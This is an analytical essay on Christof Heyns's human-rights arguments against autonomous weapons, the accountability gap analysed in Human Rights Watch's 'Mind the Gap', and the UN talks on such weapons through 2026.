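In the 2017 article, he replied that human rights "are not about numbers". He pointed out that we do not always choose the safest option. Torture remains forbidden even if it would save lives in a particular case, and respect for privacy limits mass surveillance even if more of it would stop terrorists. He also cited a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the people on board.

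These comparisons support the argument from dignity better than the argument from accountability. Torture gravely wrongs its victim, which is why we refuse to do it even to save others. Having no one to hold accountable is a lesser wrong, and the right to life is at stake on both sides. The 30 civilians whom the machines would have spared have a right not to die arbitrarily, which is the first of Heyns's two components of the right to life. It would be strange to sacrifice them so that someone could answer for their deaths.

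Heyns had a better answer: combine the technology with human control. He thought commanders might even have a duty to use machines that improved targeting, so long as humans kept meaningful control. If supervised machines made 15 mistakes in 100 strikes, insisting on supervision would result in five additional deaths rather than 30. It is uncertain whether the number would stay that low. Shany expects that as machines become faster and more complex, humans will understand their decisions less and supervise them less effectively. States may then have to choose between better performance and better control.

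Over these years Heyns's position hardened. In 2013 he warned of a potential accountability gap and asked for a moratorium. By 2017 he believed that weapons without meaningful human control violate the rights to life and dignity, and that states should ban them. In the 2020 lecture he said that full autonomy was not an area to enter "in the first place" because of the lack of accountability. He may have remained less certain about the weapons' overall effect on the right to life. In *Autonomous Use of Force*, Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021) considered whether anyone can be sure that such weapons are "unequivocally negative" for that right during armed conflict.

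### Autonomous weapons in police hands

Heyns thought the case against autonomous weapons was even stronger in policing. His 2014 report lists machines that companies were already offering to police forces and private security firms. A South African company was producing a drone to control unruly crowds, and a German company had developed a system that automatically releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning. Because many of these devices are not designed to kill, he dropped "lethal" from his term for autonomous weapons.

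Police officers must consider the individual in front of them and his intentions much more closely than soldiers do. Heyns doubted that a machine could judge human intentions well enough, and most unmanned systems cannot make an arrest. When he presented the report, he said that police officers' reduced personal involvement raises the question of who is responsible if things go wrong (UN News, *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*).

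More of the deaths caused by police machines would be unlawful, because the laws of war would not excuse them. That strengthens the case under the first component of the right to life. It strengthens the case under the second component less, because accountability may be easier to achieve at home. The witnesses and police records are in the same country as the victim's family, and the family can sue its own government without facing the immunity that protects foreign states. However, the family may be no better off if the government uses the machines to suppress its opponents and also controls the courts.

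### Moral responsibility and dignity

In 2013 Heyns also described a "vacuum of moral responsibility" that would remain even if every death were lawful. If a weapon correctly identifies an enemy fighter and kills him, there is no crime to punish and no violation to compensate. Yet Heyns believed that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and so "internalize" the cost of each life lost. He feared that when a machine makes the decision, nobody has the death on their conscience, and that over time people might lose some of the revulsion that makes them try to avoid wars.

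Heyns developed this into an argument about dignity. The programmer or commander of an autonomous weapon decides in advance, from hypothetical cases, what kind of person it will kill. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death sentence, which prevents a judge from considering the particular prisoner. A human soldier may also hold back when the law allows him to fire. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. Heyns thought there would be no such mercy if machines made these decisions.

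Legal reform could not meet the objection based on dignity. Even if a state accepted strict liability for every death and promised to compensate every family, the enemy fighter would still have died without anyone considering whether to spare him. The same would be true if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Heyns concluded that dignity rules out full autonomy in both cases.

Much of modern warfare already fails Heyns's test. A gunner who shells a position ten miles away does not consider whether to spare any particular soldier there. Heyns conceded that people under attack often have no real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but replied that they can at least hope for mercy, and that autonomous weapons would remove even that hope. But once a shell is in the air, a soldier under artillery fire has little more to hope for than one facing an autonomous weapon. Before that,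 the gunner could have decided not to fire, just as the colonel could have decided not to send the weapon. The colonel may also feel the weight of the deaths that follow, even though she never chose the victims.

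## How "Mind the Gap" agrees with Heyns and where it differs

Heyns listed the people who might escape responsibility, but he did not work out how a case would proceed in any country's courts. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) provides much of that detail. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, wrote the report with help from the clinic's students. It concludes that the people who build and use fully autonomous weapons, over which no human keeps meaningful control, would usually escape both criminal punishment and civil liability.

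### The colonel's defence

Human Rights Watch thinks the colonel would be directly guilty only if she sent the weapon out intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. Schmitt would also convict her for ordering an indiscriminate attack. In all other cases, Human Rights Watch thinks a prosecutor would have to rely on command responsibility, treating the weapon as the colonel's subordinate. It sees four obstacles: the weapon commits no crime, the colonel may not know that it is about to attack unlawfully, she cannot punish it and cannot always stop it (the communications link may fail, for instance), and she may lack effective control over it. The last two are hardly separate, because the war crimes tribunals define effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

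The most interesting obstacle is knowledge. Suppose another weapon of the same model had already killed a plumber carrying pipes. Human Rights Watch asks whether that would put the colonel on notice about that one machine or about every machine with the same programming. It also asks whether one kind of mistake, such as taking a civilian for a fighter, would warn her of other kinds, such as misjudging how many bystanders an attack may kill. It leaves both questions open. The first seems fairly easy, because two copies of a program share their flaws as two soldiers do not. A report about the plumber should count as a warning about the whole model, if the army passes it on to her.

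Human Rights Watch argues that a weapon could commit one criminal act after another before a commander had such a warning, and that no human would have a duty to stop it until then. By contrast, a human soldier who commits a crime is guilty from the start, whatever the commander knew.

This comparison depends on Human Rights Watch's unusual definition of a "criminal act" as anything that would be a crime if done with intent. A weapon that mistakes roofing for a rocket launcher commits a criminal act in this sense. But as Heller pointed out, a soldier who made the same honest mistake would also go unpunished, because he would have committed no war crime. The period before notice matters more for mistakes that people seldom make. Almost any soldier would recognize that a man with his hands up is surrendering, so a court would probably infer that a soldier who shot him did so deliberately. A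 machine might shoot him because nobody had trained it to recognize raised hands as a sign of surrender.

### Suing the army or the manufacturer

On civil liability, Human Rights Watch concentrates on the United States because American courts are unusually favorable to plaintiffs and American companies are among the leaders in the technology. It reasons that victims who fail there are unlikely to succeed elsewhere. That does not quite follow, since a country can be generous to people injured by defective products and much less generous to people injured by its army. Britain's Supreme Court, for example, allowed the families of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the government, though it kept the government's immunity for high-level policy and for decisions made in the heat of battle.

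The US government is immune from civil suits unless it has agreed to accept them. It has accepted many kinds, but not claims over policy choices, wartime combat or events in a foreign country. All three exceptions could apply to a suit by the family of the man with the roofing. In *Koohi v. United States*, the relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 could not sue the government because shooting down the airliner was a combat activity. The manufacturer of the air-defence weapon was immune for the same reason.

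Military contractors have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a helicopter crash that killed a serviceman. A manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company did not deliberately hide a danger the government did not know about. If the manufacturer had known that its weapon misidentified tools as guns and had hidden this, it would lose the *Boyle* defence but could still claim the immunity for combat.

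These immunities have little to do with autonomy. They already protect the makers of helicopters and missiles, and the family would probably have done no better in court if a soldier had shot the man. So the American cases show that civil law would not make up for a failure of criminal law, but not that autonomous weapons would make civil claims harder.

Human Rights Watch's argument about software is more specific to these weapons. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design. A court can infer such a defect when a car's brakes fail, because brakes that work as designed do not fail. But it could not infer one from a civilian's death alone, because the laws of war permit some civilian deaths and a weapon that works as designed might cause them. Courts also appear not to have applied the manufacturing defect doctrine to software, where "nothing tangible is manufactured".

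The family could instead claim that the design was defective. Courts sometimes ask whether a product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but they have found even cruise control too complicated for that test. The alternative is to weigh the product's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design. A new kind of weapon may have few comparable designs, and expert witnesses are expensive. American courts have also refused to let people sue the makers of custom-built trains and factory equipment. Human Rights Watch expects them to treat a weapon built to an army's specifications the same way.

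Good records would remove part of this difficulty. If the weapon's log showed that it had aimed at the man and labelled his roofing a rocket launcher, nobody could claim he was an incidental casualty of an attack on someone else. The family would have proved that the weapon made a mistake, but they would still have to prove that it was defective. They would also have to obtain the log first, and Human Rights Watch expects that the government would call the technology a state secret.

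### Shared conclusions and shared sources

Heyns had already made several of these points briefly. He and Human Rights Watch agree that nobody can hold a machine responsible, that commanders may know too little to be guilty, that victims can rarely sue, and that without accountability there is less to deter unlawful killing.

Heyns and *Mind the Gap* did not reach these conclusions independently. On deterrence, Heyns cited *Losing Humanity* (2012), an earlier report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic. *Mind the Gap* quotes his remark about widespread concern that letting these weapons kill people "may denigrate the value of life itself". Both also cite Sparrow's "Killer Robots" and work by the scholar Heather Roff, one of the outside reviewers of *Mind the Gap*.

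Human Rights Watch is more confident than Heyns that the gap would exist. In 2013 Heyns called the gap potential and said it depended on whether every candidate for responsibility was ruled out. "Mind the Gap" considers the gap likely under present law and calls the hurdles to accountability "monumental". Its legal research gives Heyns's conditional argument some of the support it lacked. It does not establish that "all" use would go unpunished, as he feared, because it accepts that a court could convict a commander who used the weapon to murder civilians. It also does not separately discuss political leaders, whom Heyns had included among his candidates.

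### Why blaming the state is not enough

Heyns treated individual and state responsibility together, whereas Human Rights Watch focuses on the personal accountability of people and companies. It says that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. Even if responsibility were assigned, however, it finds that victims could hardly ever make that state pay in its own courts.

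"Mind the Gap" gives reasons for holding a particular person accountable. Punishment deters that person and others, and it shows victims that their lives mattered. It also prevents collective blame, which can lead to revenge. Human Rights Watch cites the international judge Antonio Cassese's observation that trials had shown that not all Germans were responsible for the Holocaust. These reasons partly explain why state responsibility might be inadequate, which Heyns had not explained in 2013. But they apply only if there is an offender. If the colonel, the sergeant and the programmers all took proper care, punishing one of them would give the family a scapegoat.

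The two also rely on different law. Heyns eventually relied on the right to life itself, while "Mind the Gap" relies on the duty to prosecute war crimes and the right to a remedy. The duty to prosecute helps its case less than one might expect. The Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute "grave breaches", such as wilfully targeting civilians, but if nobody had a guilty mind, there was no grave breach for the state to prosecute.

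The right to a remedy is more useful because it covers every violation of human rights, whether or not anyone committed a crime. It also comes close to Heyns's argument that a state which fails to ensure accountability commits a second violation. Human Rights Watch cites a 2004 comment in which the Human Rights Committee said that a failure to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute could be a separate breach of the treaty on civil and political rights. On both accounts, a state that refused to investigate the man's death would wrong him again. Neither source of law clearly establishes a second violation when a state investigates honestly and finds nobody to punish.

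### Compensation and Heyns's repairs

Some lawyers have proposed no-fault compensation for accidents with self-driving cars, and the United States already uses it for injuries from vaccines. Under such a scheme, the man's family would only have to prove that the weapon had harmed him. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this. It also objects that these schemes exist to encourage products that are risky but good for society, and it does not think autonomous weapons qualify. Its main objection is that compensation without fault is no substitute for accountability, because it assigns no blame and does little to deter.

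The objection about blame is sound, but the one about deterrence is weaker, because a government that had to pay for every civilian its weapons killed would have a reason to use them less often. Crootof made this argument for strict state liability.

Heyns was more open to payments of this kind. He noted that some states fighting in Afghanistan made amends for civilian deaths even where nobody had recognised a violation of the laws of war, and he thought such practices "reaffirm the value of life". Human Rights Watch observes that similar payments are voluntary and involve no admission of legal fault, so they do even less than a no-fault scheme to deter or punish.

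Heyns also suggested several repairs to the law in paragraph 81 of his 2013 report:

- States could assign responsibility in advance, as a condition of using the weapons.
- They could install recording devices and review the footage of every lethal use.
- They could split responsibility among the people involved.
- They could amend the rules on command responsibility.
- They could put more weight on state responsibility, except where non-state groups use the weapons.

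These proposals would not all meet Human Rights Watch's objections. An amended rule could make a commander liable even though her weapon had committed no crime, which would remove the first of the four obstacles. Recordings would help show when she had been warned. But assigning responsibility in advance cannot give the chosen person a guilty mind, and splitting it among several companies would achieve nothing if a court found them all immune. Putting more emphasis on state responsibility would not satisfy Human Rights Watch, because it wants individual offenders punished.

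### A ban or a moratorium

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its main argument against merely regulating them draws on the history of cluster munitions. Before a 2008 treaty banned cluster munitions, even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas, though their defenders often said that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch expects that autonomous weapons would likewise spread from permitted uses to prohibited ones.

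In 2013 Heyns asked only for a moratorium, and he accepted that the weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances. He also warned that they would be hard to restrict, because they combine technologies with many other uses. He praised a 2012 US Department of Defense directive that barred the weapons unless they went through special procedures, and called it a form of moratorium.

Heyns, however, made the bolder claim that a weapon is already unlawful if nobody can be held accountable for what it does. Human Rights Watch instead uses the gap as a reason to make new law. That position is easier to defend, since states can ban a weapon for any reason they find persuasive, and it avoids Crootof's objection to Heyns's claim.

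By 2017 the two positions had nearly converged. Heyns then wanted to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, which Human Rights Watch calls fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic have since asked for more. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), they argue that autonomous weapons threaten several rights, including the right to life and the right to a remedy. They call for a treaty to ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to regulate the rest. Heyns's example of a weapon sent into a building to find and kill one commander would probably fall under the ban on targeting people, though he thought a human might well keep meaningful control over it.

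### What states have agreed

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* repeats this phrase in its account of the later talks. It also reports growing support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restrict the others.

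The principle rules out blaming the robot, and Heyns and Human Rights Watch rule it out too. But the principle does not ensure that some human will be guilty, because a court that refuses to blame the robot can also acquit the colonel.

The GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that runs the talks, later turned such principles into a draft. Its *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) holds states and individuals responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons, so the colonel would answer for sending the weapon into the district. The draft also tells states to ensure individual accountability by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, but it does not specify who in that chain should answer if everybody acted reasonably.

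Two of Heyns's proposed remedies appear in a weaker form in the December draft from the GGE on LAWS. He wanted a review of every lethal use, while the draft would require internal investigations only of incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. He also wanted responsibility assigned in advance, and the draft's responsible chain of command is a step towards that. The draft does not mention recording devices, though at the group's final session in 2026 one delegation praised provisions on "traceability" in a newer draft, according to a United Nations transcript. The December draft puts several duties on states but does not make them pay victims, and it neither splits liability nor amends the rules on command responsibility.

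Another part of that draft might do more to narrow the gap than the part on accountability. It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. States should also restrict the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The colonel could then hardly defend herself by saying the weapon was unpredictable, because releasing an unpredictable weapon would itself be a violation, though whether it would also be a crime is a separate question.

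These provisions did not settle the argument about human control. The draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) insists, as Heyns did, that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Türkiye took the opposite side, stating in another United Nations transcript that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards.

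The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to Heyns's, except that it covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors and computers, the components that make up the weapon may change from one attack to the next. That would make Heyns's first repair harder, because an army cannot easily name the person responsible for each part of a weapon before it knows what the parts are. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the experts' text as incomplete but good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

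At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

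States disagreed in much the same way as they had in 2013. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that some wanted new rules to close accountability gaps, while others, including Russia and the United States, said existing law was sufficient. Britain had told Heyns the same when he presented his report, and European diplomats named it in November among the states that resisted binding rules.
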